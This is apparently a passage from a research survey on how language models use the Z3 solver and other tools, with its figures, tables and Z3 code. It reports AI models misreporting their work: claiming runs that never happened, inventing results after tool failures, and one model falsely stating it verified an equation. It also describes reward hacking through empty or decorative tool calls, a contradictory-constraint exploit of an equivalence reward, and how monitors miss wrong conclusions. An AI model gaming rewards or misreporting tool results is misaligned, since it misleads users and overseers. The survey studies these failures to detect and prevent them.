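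Claude's lead over Z3, 83.0% to 74.5%, is less certain than it looks. None of Claude's programs were invalid, so the study's breakdown by error type should cover every error. For Z3 the breakdown adds up to 12%, but its accuracy implies 25.5%. For Claude's own judgments the breakdown adds up to 19.8%, and by these totals Z3 would be ahead. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Z3's definite verdicts can also be wrong. In one example, the passage requires each party to return materials on request, and the claim is that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The formalization added permissions, return obligations and clauses about what survives the agreement, none of which the passage supports. A verdict from those formulas would therefore not show whether the claim follows from the passage.

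A model that reports a different verdict from Z3's may therefore be correcting a poor formalization, which is reasonable if the model tells the user. GPT-5 similarly disclosed its extra axiom in the Olympic medals case. In the contract example, a useful report would give Z3's verdict as Neutral and add that the claim follows if the agreement states the purpose. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict, so that a lawyer can decide whether to accept them.

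### Claims of runs that never happened

Other studies report models explicitly and falsely claiming to have run something, mostly ordinary code and simple tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) lists four conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Users sometimes confronted the model about such fabrications and sometimes did not. In other conversations, the model gave the value of a short piece of code without explaining how it got the answer. Such an answer contains no false claim, but a user could easily assume that the model had run the code.

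It is often unclear whether a model's false claim is deliberate. Halstead and Westover, in an undated post about OpenAI's o3-mini, asked the model for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that the reasoning trace often reveals deliberate deception on difficult requests like this. If a model shows no trace, a false claim could also come from hallucination or a tendency to please the user.

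The software around the model can cause false claims too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents, mostly built on older models, with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Some agents reported tool results when no tool had run. This happened in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

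Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. With a solver, a model would write a correct Z3 program, immediately add "Final answer: unsat", and leave a program that looks as if Z3 had run it.

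The model still invented a result, but a different interface might have prevented many of these cases. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with the model's native function-calling format. A developer can also stop the model's output as soon as it writes a call.

Scoring only the final answer can hide invented results. Gurram scored Gemini-2.0-Flash at 63.4% with a test that looked for words from a reference text, but at 5.6% with a validator that checked which calls had run and what they returned. The reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers, so an invented weather report could pass if it named the right city.

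Newer models still make false claims of this kind. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a summary by OpenAI's automated monitor, the model changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script had hardcoded the known target instead of computing it from the integral.

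OpenAI says the absolute rates of misaligned behavior in its internal coding work are low, though higher than with earlier models. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. These categories are much broader than false claims about solvers, so their rates don't show how often such claims occur.

### Runs that return nothing usable

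Sometimes the tool runs but gives no answer. Z3 may return `unknown`, or a program may end without printing anything. The model then has to report the failure, and how the tool signals it seems to matter a great deal.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about fictional records, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. In nearly all of these, the model presented a value that the tool's output didn't support, and in the rest it gave a false reason for not answering. The 14.1% includes answers that repeated a corrupted value as if it were real.

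No answers were dishonest when the tool's response had the status "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and a placeholder replaced the value. Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state, on a separate line before its answer, whether the tool had returned a usable value. This reduced the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. The rates are based on labels from another Gemini model, which one person checked on a sample of 30 responses.

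None of these tools was a solver, but the finding probably applies to Z3's `unknown` result, because a program can still exit normally after receiving it. A developer can convert `unknown` and empty output into explicit errors before the model reads them, as Sethi and colleagues suggest for tools in general.

A model without tools may invent nearly everything the prompt demands. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a paper on genome design, asked three models without tools for plans containing six quantities that only the tools could supply. The models invented between 97.1% and 100% of them. Explicit instructions against fabrication lowered the rate to 0% for two models and 2.1% for the third. The test was small and deliberately adversarial, so it doesn't predict fabrication rates in ordinary use. But it suggests that the contract study might have produced different answers if the prompt had told models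 what to do without a solver.

### Three conditions for a correct answer

A model can also misreport the result of a solver run that worked. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) separates this error from errors in earlier steps. The paper considers yes-or-no questions about whether a property holds. A model translates the question into a formula φ that describes a counterexample. The solver then returns a verdict *v* with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can check. The certificate can be a satisfying assignment for sat or a refutation proof for unsat. If the verdict is unsat and the formula is small, the checker can instead try every assignment.

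A fixed rule ρ turns the verdict into an answer: the property holds if *v* is unsat and fails if *v* is sat. During narration, a model then writes the text *a*. With *D* for the correct verdict on a formula, φ′ for the formula the user intended, and *e*(*a*) for the conclusion stated in the text, the three faithfulness conditions are:

- *D*(φ) = *D*(φ′): the model's formula has the same verdict as the intended one.
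- *v* = *D*(φ): the reported verdict is correct for the model's formula.
- *e*(*a*) = ρ(*v*): the text states the conclusion that follows from the verdict.

If all three hold, the user gets the right answer. A certificate can establish only that the verdict is correct for the formula.

The condition on formalization is weaker than faithful translation, because it requires only that the formula get the same verdict as a faithful one. Misreading "left of" as "immediately left of" violates the condition for the question about Bob and chair 2, but not for the question of whether Ann must sit in chair 1, because both formulas are unsat in that case.

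### What a monitor has to compare

A monitor is a program that checks the model's text before the user sees it. It could check that the text restates the solver's verdict correctly, or that the text's conclusion fits the restated verdict. Huang and Deng prove that neither check catches every wrong conclusion, so the monitor has to compare the conclusion with the solver's verdict.

The question about Bob and chair 2 shows why. Z3's actual verdict is sat, so he need not sit there:

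| Text the model writes | Restated verdict against Z3's | Conclusion against restated verdict | Conclusion against Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 returned sat, so Bob need not sit there | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Z3 returned sat, so Bob must sit there | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Z3 returned unsat, so Bob must sit there | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Z3 returned unsat, so Bob need not sit there | Flag | Flag | Pass |

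A monitor that doesn't check the conclusion can't distinguish "sat, so Bob must" from the correct text. One without access to Z3's verdict can't distinguish "unsat, so Bob must" from a correct report of some other run. Using both checks would catch both wrong conclusions, but only because together they cover the conclusion and the real verdict. The recommended monitor accepts the text in the last row, where the model misstates the verdict but still reaches the right conclusion, because it checks the answer and not the explanation.

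To make the comparison, the monitor has to compute ρ(*v*), which is already the right answer if the formalization is faithful. Huang and Deng therefore recommend that software give the user this value directly instead of the model's conclusion. For the contract claims, a short function that uses `check` from the earlier program is enough:

```python
def answer(passage, claim):
    if check(passage) != sat:
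        return "No answer: contradictory passage or unknown"
    without = check(passage, Not(claim))
    with_claim = check(passage, claim)
    if without == unsat:
        return "Entailment"
    if with_claim == unsat:
        return "Contradiction"
    if without == sat and with_claim == sat:
        return "Neutral"
    return "No answer: Z3 returned unknown"
```

The function never reads the model's text, so a false report can't change the label. It also keeps unknown separate from Neutral, two results that a poorly written script might merge. The label can still be wrong if the formulas misstate the contract. *PEN-STACK* applies a similar principle to numbers. With its tool layer in place, an audit of forty design goals per model family found no quantity that differed from the result of a direct tool call.

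In Huang and Deng's experiments, models rarely misreported the solver's verdict when the prompt contained no misleading material. Four of five small open models always reported the conclusion that followed from the verdict, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When an adversary planted misleading text in the material the models read, the models often reversed verified conclusions. Stronger instructions reduced these reversals but did not eliminate them.

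In a separate test of the same models, DeepSeek-R1-8B tried to work out satisfiability itself instead of reporting the verdict the solver had already given it, and routinely ran out of time.

These experiments used formulas with only eight or ten variables, yes-or-no answers and a fixed two-line format, so a script could easily read the model's conclusion. If the model answered in ordinary prose, a monitor would have to work out what it had concluded, and could get that wrong. Software that derives the answer avoids this problem, but only for questions that the verdict settles. If a user asks *why* Ann must sit in chair 1, unsat confirms that she must but doesn't determine the explanation, which a model still has to write.

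## Testing whether the answer depends on the tool

A log can show that Z3 ran a faithful program and returned the seating Ann, Bob, Cy, and that the model reported this seating. It can't show whether the model would have reported another seating if Z3 had returned one. To find out, researchers change something about the tool and see whether the answer changes too.

### From reasoning traces to tool results

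The method comes from research on chains of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left. If the answer stopped changing early, the later sentences probably had no influence on it. A related test adds a mistake to the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies both tests to several styles of reasoning. Added mistakes changed the answer most often when the model split the question into parts and answered each part separately.

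A weakness of these tests is that nobody knows exactly how the answer *should* change after an edit to free text. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Breaking the Chain* by using tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate structure. In one task, the model fills in a checklist about a claim and then gives a verdict. The researchers edited the checklist so that it implied a different verdict, and asked again. On average, the original verdict matched the model's own checklist in about 72% of cases, but both the original and the new verdict matched their checklists in only about 49%. Agreement between the steps and the answer therefore overstates how much the answer depends on the steps.

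When a tool computed the verdict from the checklist, most of this gap disappeared. But Somov and colleagues counted the tool's result as the model's answer. Their test therefore shows that the models passed the edited checklist to the tool, but not whether they would have reported its result.

### Replacing the result

Suppose a tester pauses the model just after it has called Z3. The tester lets it continue several times from the same trace and program, sometimes with the result Ann-Bob-Cy and sometimes with Ann-Cy-Bob. Both seatings obey the rules. A simple dependence score is the difference between two rates:

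*D* = P(model reports Ann-Cy-Bob, given that Z3 returns Ann-Cy-Bob) − P(model reports Ann-Cy-Bob, given that Z3 returns Ann-Bob-Cy)

If the model reports Ann-Cy-Bob in 18 of 20 runs where Z3 returns it and in 2 of 20 runs where Z3 returns the other seating, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the model always follows Z3's result, and 0 means the result makes no difference. The subtraction accounts for runs where the model would have given that answer anyway.

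Returning Cy-Ann-Bob would be a less fair test, because it puts Cy in chair 1, which is forbidden. A good model should reject that seating and keep its own, but a model that ignores Z3 would do the same. For some questions, the tester has no fair answer to substitute. "Must Ann sit in chair 1?" has only one right answer, so any other verdict would be false.

Most published studies test this by giving the model false tool results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools, including a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems. They multiplied or divided every number in the code's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases when they could solve the problem without the tool.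 The overall rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

The tool call itself seems to make the models more likely to adopt an altered output. When six of the models received the same altered outputs as information from the user, they adopted 1.8% of the outputs, compared with 40.2% after a tool call. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again.

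A reader could not have predicted from the trace which results the models would adopt. Even in runs where two Qwen models adopted the false number, they noted a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and mentioned the correct value in 64% to 73%.

These rates measure how often a model relies on results it shouldn't, so a low rate is good. A model that uses its solver sensibly should have a high score when both results are valid and a low adoption rate when the new result is false.

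Some models correct false tool results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) secretly replaced one tool result with a false one in each of 31 easy mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the software made the models review their work before submitting it, both scored 100% again. In one case, the tool gave only the root 8 for the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0, and Haiku factored the equation to find the missing root, 3. But in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs, the model only repeated the call, and it got the true value because the researchers altered just one result per run. A solver with a lasting bug would have returned the same false result.

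A model that gives a wrong final answer may have accepted the tool's false result at once, or checked it and still drawn the wrong conclusion, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates these cases by pairing clean and corrupted runs while leaving the original data available for checking. An equivalent test for a solver would leave the seating rules in view and record whether the model checks the returned seating against them.

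A tester can also change the tool call instead of the result. Gurram replaced one argument of an agent's first call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, so that the tool returned a correct result for the wrong input. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 points. A panel of LLM judges that saw only descriptions of the tasks estimated an increase of 2.5 points on the same pairs, so a poor grader can miss nearly all of a tool's influence.

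### Ignoring correct results

Models also ignore correct tool results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to combine mathematical reasoning with Python. In one problem, a model concluded in prose that the answer was 18. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still gave 18 as its final answer.

A language model examined more than 32,000 cases. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the tested model's reasoning and the code's result, and the tested model followed its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of errors occurred because the model ignored a correct result from the code.

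Unlike Yang and colleagues, Xu's group did not alter any results. Their percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the models ignored a correct result overall. The two studies also tested different models, so they don't conflict. Some models follow false results on problems they could solve alone, and some reject true ones.

A dependence score also applies only to the conditions tested. With a neutral prompt, nearly every narration in Huang and Deng's experiments matched the solver's verdict. Under pressure from the user, Llama contradicted a verified verdict 62% of the time and Qwen 23%.

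### Removing the tool or its result

The simplest test is to run the same questions with and without the tool and measure the difference in accuracy. Olausson and colleagues used a version of this test in 2023, when they had a model evaluate its own formulas without the prover.

A tool that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others has the same average effect on accuracy as one that does nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, therefore compares the answers to each question with and without tools and sorts the pairs into four groups: both right, both wrong, corrected by the tool, and spoiled by it. Most tool calls came on questions that the model already answered correctly without tools, and these calls mainly confirmed the answer. Many of the remaining calls failed to correct wrong answers.

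Offering a tool can change a model's answer even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from memory, with and without an irrelevant tool available. The share of questions answered fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In such cases, the difference between the two conditions is weak evidence of how the tool's results affect the answer.

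A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the tool in place and withholding only its result. Sethi and colleagues did this in their study of failed tools, where any record a model reported had to be invented. The rate of dishonest answers was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a framework for building agents. With a solver, an answer after an empty result is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to find a seating itself. The answer is dishonest only if the model credits it to Z3.

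Withholding or corrupting every tool result can also disrupt the run. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering questions about it. When they replaced the requested crops with random ones, the accuracy of one model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% on one benchmark. But in 84.8% of those runs, the model kept requesting crops until it reached the call limit. Forcing it to answer at that point recovered part of the loss. The remaining loss is a better estimate of how much the requested crops contributed, though it may include other reactions to the bad crops.

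### Stopping before the call

Lanham and colleagues' truncation test also works for tools. The tester stops the model after it has written the Z3 program but before it sees the result, and asks it for an answer. The score is the share of cases in which this early answer differs from the final one. If the model gives Ann, Bob, Cy both times, the result did not change its answer.

The image study combined this test with replaced results. For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues measured how much more probable the right option was than the strongest wrong one before the call, after the real crop, and after an irrelevant crop from the same image. With DeepEyes, another of the models, this lead grew by an average of 0.412 after the real crop and 0.359 after the irrelevant one. Most of the gain also appeared with the irrelevant crop, and only 0.053 came from what the requested crop showed.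 Comparing only the answers before and after the call would have made the whole gain appear to come from the tool.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the irrelevant crop had almost no effect, and the real one added 0.198 on average. In the 64% of calls where the lead was already above 0.95 beforehand, the crop's content added almost nothing. In the rest, it added 0.55.

The same measurement would work for a solver, with the other valid seating as the replacement. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which limits it to open models. Stopping the model and asking for an answer requires less access, but a model made to answer early may guess, and the guess may match the final answer by chance, especially if the only options are sat and unsat.

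### Changing the rules and rerunning the program

Replacing Z3's result tests whether the model's answer depends on that result, but not whether the program's output depends on the rules. A model can get a perfect dependence score by writing a program that ignores the rules and just prints "Ann, Bob, Cy", then reporting whatever the program returns.

To test that second link, the tester changes a rule and runs the same program again. The score is the share of changed problems for which the program gives a correct answer. This code compares three programs under the original rule about Cy and two changed ones:

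```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
rules = [And(c >= 1, c <= 3) for c in (ann, bob, cy)]
rules += [Distinct(ann, bob, cy), ann < bob]

def run(*constraints):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(*constraints)
    return s.model() if s.check() == sat else "unsat"

for cy_rule in (cy != 1, cy == 1, And(cy != 1, cy != 3)):
    print(run(*rules, cy_rule))               # full program
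    print(run(*rules, cy_rule, ann == 1))     # Ann's chair fixed
    print(run(ann == 1, bob == 2, cy == 3))   # hardcoded seating
```

| Program | Original: Cy is not in chair 1 | Changed: Cy is in chair 1 | Added: Cy is not in chair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Ann-Bob-Cy or Ann-Cy-Bob | Cy-Ann-Bob | Ann-Cy-Bob |
| Ann fixed in chair 1 | Ann-Bob-Cy or Ann-Cy-Bob | unsat (wrong) | Ann-Cy-Bob |
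| Hardcoded seating | Ann-Bob-Cy | Ann-Bob-Cy (wrong) | Ann-Bob-Cy (wrong) |

Changing the rule to "Cy is in chair 1" exposes both the hardcoded seating and the fixed chair, but adding "Cy is not in chair 3" exposes only the hardcoded seating, because Ann still sits in chair 1 in the one remaining arrangement. The tester therefore has to choose a change that rules out the suspected value. For example, adding the rule about chair 3 would not have exposed a hardcoded Ann-Cy-Bob, because that seating would still be correct.

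The tester must edit the existing program rather than ask the model for a new one, since the model could solve the changed puzzle in its trace and hardcode the new seating. Sometimes the program has no rule to edit, as with the hardcoded program, which contains nothing about Cy. A reader can see that the rule is missing from a three-line program but might overlook this in a program of three hundred lines. Programs that receive the problem's values only when they run are easier to test, because the tester can supply new values without editing the code.

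A failure shows that the program's guarantee doesn't extend to the changed problem. It doesn't prove that the program copied anything from the trace. If the model misread "left of" as "immediately left of", its program would also return unsat after the tester adds the rule about chair 3. Nor does a failure prove that the original answer was unsupported. Under the original rules Ann must sit in chair 1, so fixing her there excluded no valid seating.

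A steered program searches under all the rules but tries the trace's seating first. It passes both tests, as it should, because it rejects the trace's seating whenever that seating breaks a rule.

### When the trace and the solver agree

When a call is redundant, the trace already contains the seating that Z3 then finds. Removing the tool or stopping the model before the call therefore doesn't change the answer. Both tests give the call a score of zero, even though it supports the answer.

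Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes that would each have been enough. The trace and the solver can each be enough to produce the answer, in which case removing one doesn't change it. A low dependence score may therefore mean that the solver's check was redundant, rather than that it checked nothing.

This is usual for formalizers. In the data from Amonkar and colleagues, 44 of 45 hardcoded programs printed the answer already in the trace, but so did most independent ones, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a program was hardcoded.

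When the trace is wrong, only an independent program can still find a right answer. With an open model, a tester can deliberately write an illegal seating such as Cy-Ann-Bob into the trace, let the model continue, and count how often the final answer is legal. The tester also has to run the same traces without Z3 to find out whether the solver is responsible for the corrections, because the model may notice the mistake itself.

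Wang and colleagues' diagnosis of image models ignores this distinction. They label a run "Calling Without Looking" if the model was nearly certain of the right answer before its first call or if no crop in the run contributed anything. By this measure, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on one benchmark were failures, but the figure includes runs in which calls confirmed a right answer. The model had committed to its final answer in writing before the call in about 58% of the runs with this label, compared with about 28% of the runs that the researchers considered well calibrated. The label is reasonable for image cropping, where extra calls take time and add little, but it would be too harsh for a solver, because a run that confirms a right answer might have caught the error if the answer had been wrong.

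Replacing the result can also give a misleadingly low score here. A model that has found the seating Ann-Bob-Cy itself may keep it when Z3 returns Ann-Cy-Bob, because both are valid. The low score does matter if the model then says its seating came from Z3, which returned a different one.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

The opposite failure occurs when a model lets the tool's output replace the argument. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this Tool-Induced Myopia. In the paper's main example, a model asked for a minimum derives it step by step when it has no tool, but when given Python it tries values, finds the right number and stops.

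Such a search is enough only for some problems. Trying all six seatings proves that Ann must sit in chair 1, because there are no other seatings, but trying a thousand numbers doesn't prove that no other number gives a smaller value. All the tests above could still give the second search a high score, because the answer does depend on the code.

The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of them to compare seven models with and without a Python interpreter on four measures:

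- **Final-answer accuracy** is the share of problems with a right answer.
- **Win rate** is how often a judge preferred the reasoning in one solution to that in the other.
- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **PRM accuracy** is a score from a process reward model, which developers train to recognize wrong steps.

The last three cover only problems that the model answered correctly. These are the averages over the seven models:

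| Measure | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy (higher is better) | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Win rate (higher is better) | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Miss rate (lower is better) | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| PRM accuracy (higher is better) | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With Python, the models generally got more answers right, but their reasoning scored slightly worse. However, the judge preferred the solutions with Python for Claude Opus 4 (58.6%) and, narrowly, for o4-mini (50.9%), the two models whose accuracy rose the most. Gemini-2.0-Flash also had higher PRM accuracy with Python, and GPT-4.1-mini had lower final-answer accuracy.

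GPT-5 judged the first three measures and was also one of the seven models tested. The miss rate penalizes valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. Because the reasoning measures cover only correct answers, the solutions with Python may also cover harder problems that the model could not solve without it. This could matter a lot for o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.4% with Python.

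In the Python condition, GPT-4.1-mini used Python on only 16.4% of the problems and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 14.3%, so code output can't explain all of the gap. Having the tool available may have changed how the models wrote even when they didn't call it, as it did in *When Tools Get in the Way*.

The link with the number of tool calls is better evidence. For most models, the reasoning measures got worse as the number of calls in a solution rose, although harder problems probably also lead to more calls. Among problems solved correctly both with and without Python, logic errors were more common with Python for all seven models, while algebra errors were less common for four.

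Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten suspicious solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. They started with correct solutions that both the judge and the process reward model had marked down, then picked the ones with the most missing steps, so the figure doesn't estimate how common myopia is overall.

Myopia may not matter to a user who needs only the number. But if the user asked for a proof, the call is decorative in a way that dependence tests don't detect, because a numerical search can produce the right number without proving anything about it.

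### What each test catches and misses

| Test | Score | What it catches | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it | A tool that adds nothing on average | Useful checks of answers that were already right; effects of merely offering a tool |
| Withhold the result | Share of answers that the model falsely credits to the tool | Invented results | Whether the model uses results it does receive |
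| Stop before the call | Share of answers that change after the result | Answers settled in the trace | Whether the result could have corrected a wrong answer |
| Return another valid result | Dependence score *D* | A model that ignores the solver | Hardcoded programs; questions with only one right answer |
| Return a false result | Share of false results that the model adopts | Blind trust in the tool | The difference between checking a result and ignoring it |
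| Change a rule and rerun the program | Share of changed problems with a correct output | Hardcoded answers, and fixed values that the change rules out | Fixed values that still fit; a model that ignores the output |
| Put a wrong answer in the trace | Share of final answers that are right, with the solver minus without it | The difference between a redundant check and an empty one | Errors that the trace and the program share, such as a misread rule |
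| Compare the written arguments | Missing steps, or a judge's preference | Code output that replaces an argument | Valid arguments that differ from the reference; the judge's own errors |

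## Training and prompt design that change how the solver is used

Many models learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule, or *reward*, therefore shapes which tool calls the model learns to make. Developers who can't train a model can change its prompt, for example by warning it not to solve the problem in prose or by hiding the numbers it would need to do so.

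### Why a bonus for calling the solver is not enough

The simplest reward is one point for a right answer. Some developers add a small bonus for a tool call that runs. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) added another point if the program's constraints were equivalent to a reference version. This table applies its reward amounts, except a small one for formatting, to five responses to the seating puzzle. Every response gives the valid seating Ann, Bob, Cy.

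| Response | Right answer only | Plus 0.1 for a call that runs | Plus 1 for equivalent constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle in prose, no call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves it in prose, then imports Z3 and prints a message | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Solves it in prose, then gives Z3 only the fixed seating | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Solves it in prose, writes a faithful program, ignores the result | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
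| Writes a faithful program and reports Z3's seating | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Any response that includes a call earns the bonus, so a program that only prints a message gets as much as a faithful one. Empty programs don't earn the point for equivalent constraints, but that point still can't show whether the model used the result.

Rewarding right answers favors using the solver when the solver makes right answers more likely. If a model is right with probability *p* in prose and *q* when it relies on its program, using the program changes its average reward by *q* − *p*. This difference is close to zero on problems the model can already solve in prose, and it can be negative early in training, when many programs crash.

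A bonus for calling the tool can have a surprisingly strong effect. Sun and Meel's training method, like several others, compares each response with the rest of its group, which consists of responses to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four correct responses to a problem, and only two of them call the solver. With a bonus of 0.1 for making a call, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so the mean is 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if there were no bonus and two responses were correct and two were wrong. Training therefore pushes the model towards making any call as strongly as it would push it towards a correct answer in the second case. Some training methods avoid this by skipping problems that the model always answers correctly.

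### Empty and repeated calls

Developers have run into these problems with several kinds of tools. *DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes training a model to answer questions about images, which it could analyze by writing Python code. At first its code often failed, and it soon stopped writing any. When the researchers added a bonus for code, the model wrote working programs for a while but ended up producing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. *CodeDance* (2025) also reports comment-only code when every successful call earns a reward.

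In *S1-VL* (2026), the original tool reward gave a full score for making no calls, and the model stopped using tools. The revised version gives a full score for one call and less for each additional one. This ended the collapse in tool use, but the model in *DeepEyesV2* also settled on one call per question, so the count alone doesn't show that the calls did anything.

Models can also make too many calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry tools and, in one condition, rewarded it for making the calls in a reference solution without penalizing extra ones. The model made 18.33 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of the model's calls were repeats, and 97% of runs used up their budget before giving an answer. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were needed, the number of calls stayed within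 0.1 of the reference.

If a language model judges the process, an agent can learn to act out the steps the judge rewards. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting code, which an agent can earn by running the same test several times. The paper counters this with automatic checks that subtract a point for behavior such as consecutive repeats or commands that do nothing. The checks never add points, so the agent can't earn rewards by satisfying them.

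*OpenReward* (2025) rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of correctness, and too little when only the outcome was rewarded. The condition wouldn't help with the five seating responses because all five are correct, so any that included a call would still receive the bonus.

### Rewarding faithful constraints

Sun and Meel's study is the closest test of these rewards with a solver. It uses yes-or-no puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The puzzles come from logical formulas, so each one has a reference formula and a list of what its variables mean. After each response, Z3 checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference, and the model earns the extra point if it is. The model loses slightly more than one point for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know",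 so guessing lowers its score on average.

After training on worked solver programs and then with the full reward, Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. Without the reward for equivalence, accuracy fell to 91.2% and equivalence to 80.6%, and some programs only imported Z3 and printed "z3 imported".

Sun and Meel don't count these empty programs. About four fifths of the calls still contained an equivalent formula, so empty programs can't account for much more than a fifth, and some of the remaining calls were probably honest mistakes. Most calls therefore stayed faithful without a specific reward for it, perhaps because the worked examples had taught the model to write faithful programs and those programs helped it answer. Accuracy fell by 6 points and equivalence by more than 13, so a developer who tracked only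 accuracy would have underestimated the change.

The equivalence check compares whole formulas. In one example, the model left out one of four conditions and still earned the full reward, which was correct because the other three imply the missing one. The check is less reliable for puzzles with no solution, because contradictory formulas are never true and so are all equivalent. A model that has decided in prose that a puzzle has no solution could write the single constraint `ann != ann` and earn the extra point. Comparing the conditions one by one would prevent this, but both checks need a reference, which an ordinary user's question doesn't have.

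### Rewarding a reaction to the result

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for reacting to what its tools return. They studied search agents that earn rewards for the right format and the right answer. Such agents can do well without depending on their search results, a behavior they call tool-call hacking. They describe some of the resulting calls as "largely decorative".

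In one training method, a search agent has to state after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it used. During training, the researchers sometimes replace the cited passages with unrelated text and remeasure the agent's probability of saying "yes, helpful". The reward is the drop in that probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives zero. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the researchers insert a relevant-looking passage and reward a rise in the probability instead.

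An LLM judge accepted 67.2% and 78.0% of this agent's answers on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for an agent trained with only format and answer rewards. The new agent also had other rewards and was first trained on examples from GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing passages. The replacement test measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer, so an agent could learn to recognize bad evidence and still answer from memory, although a separate reward for agreement between answer and evidence discourages this.

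The evidence doesn't support Ma and colleagues' decision to leave out code and mathematical tools, which they justify by arguing that these tools' output becomes the answer directly and that their failures are easy to see. Sun and Meel's model made empty Z3 calls, and the models Xu, Ji and colleagues studied sometimes ignored correct results from their own code. Training with solvers could use a similar reward, swapping one valid seating for another and rewarding the model for reporting the new one. The new seating would have to be valid, since rewarding the model for reporting illegal seatings would teach it to trust the tool blindly.

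### How *Sequent-Prover* selects training examples

*Sequent-Prover*, the agent that can call Z3 in up to ten rounds, learns from selected examples instead of a reward. Its training has four steps:

1. **Teacher runs.** A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempts each training problem at least three times with access to Z3 but not to the right answer. Most of the problems are law school admission questions, FOLIO problems and ZebraLogic puzzles, with 1,000 of each.
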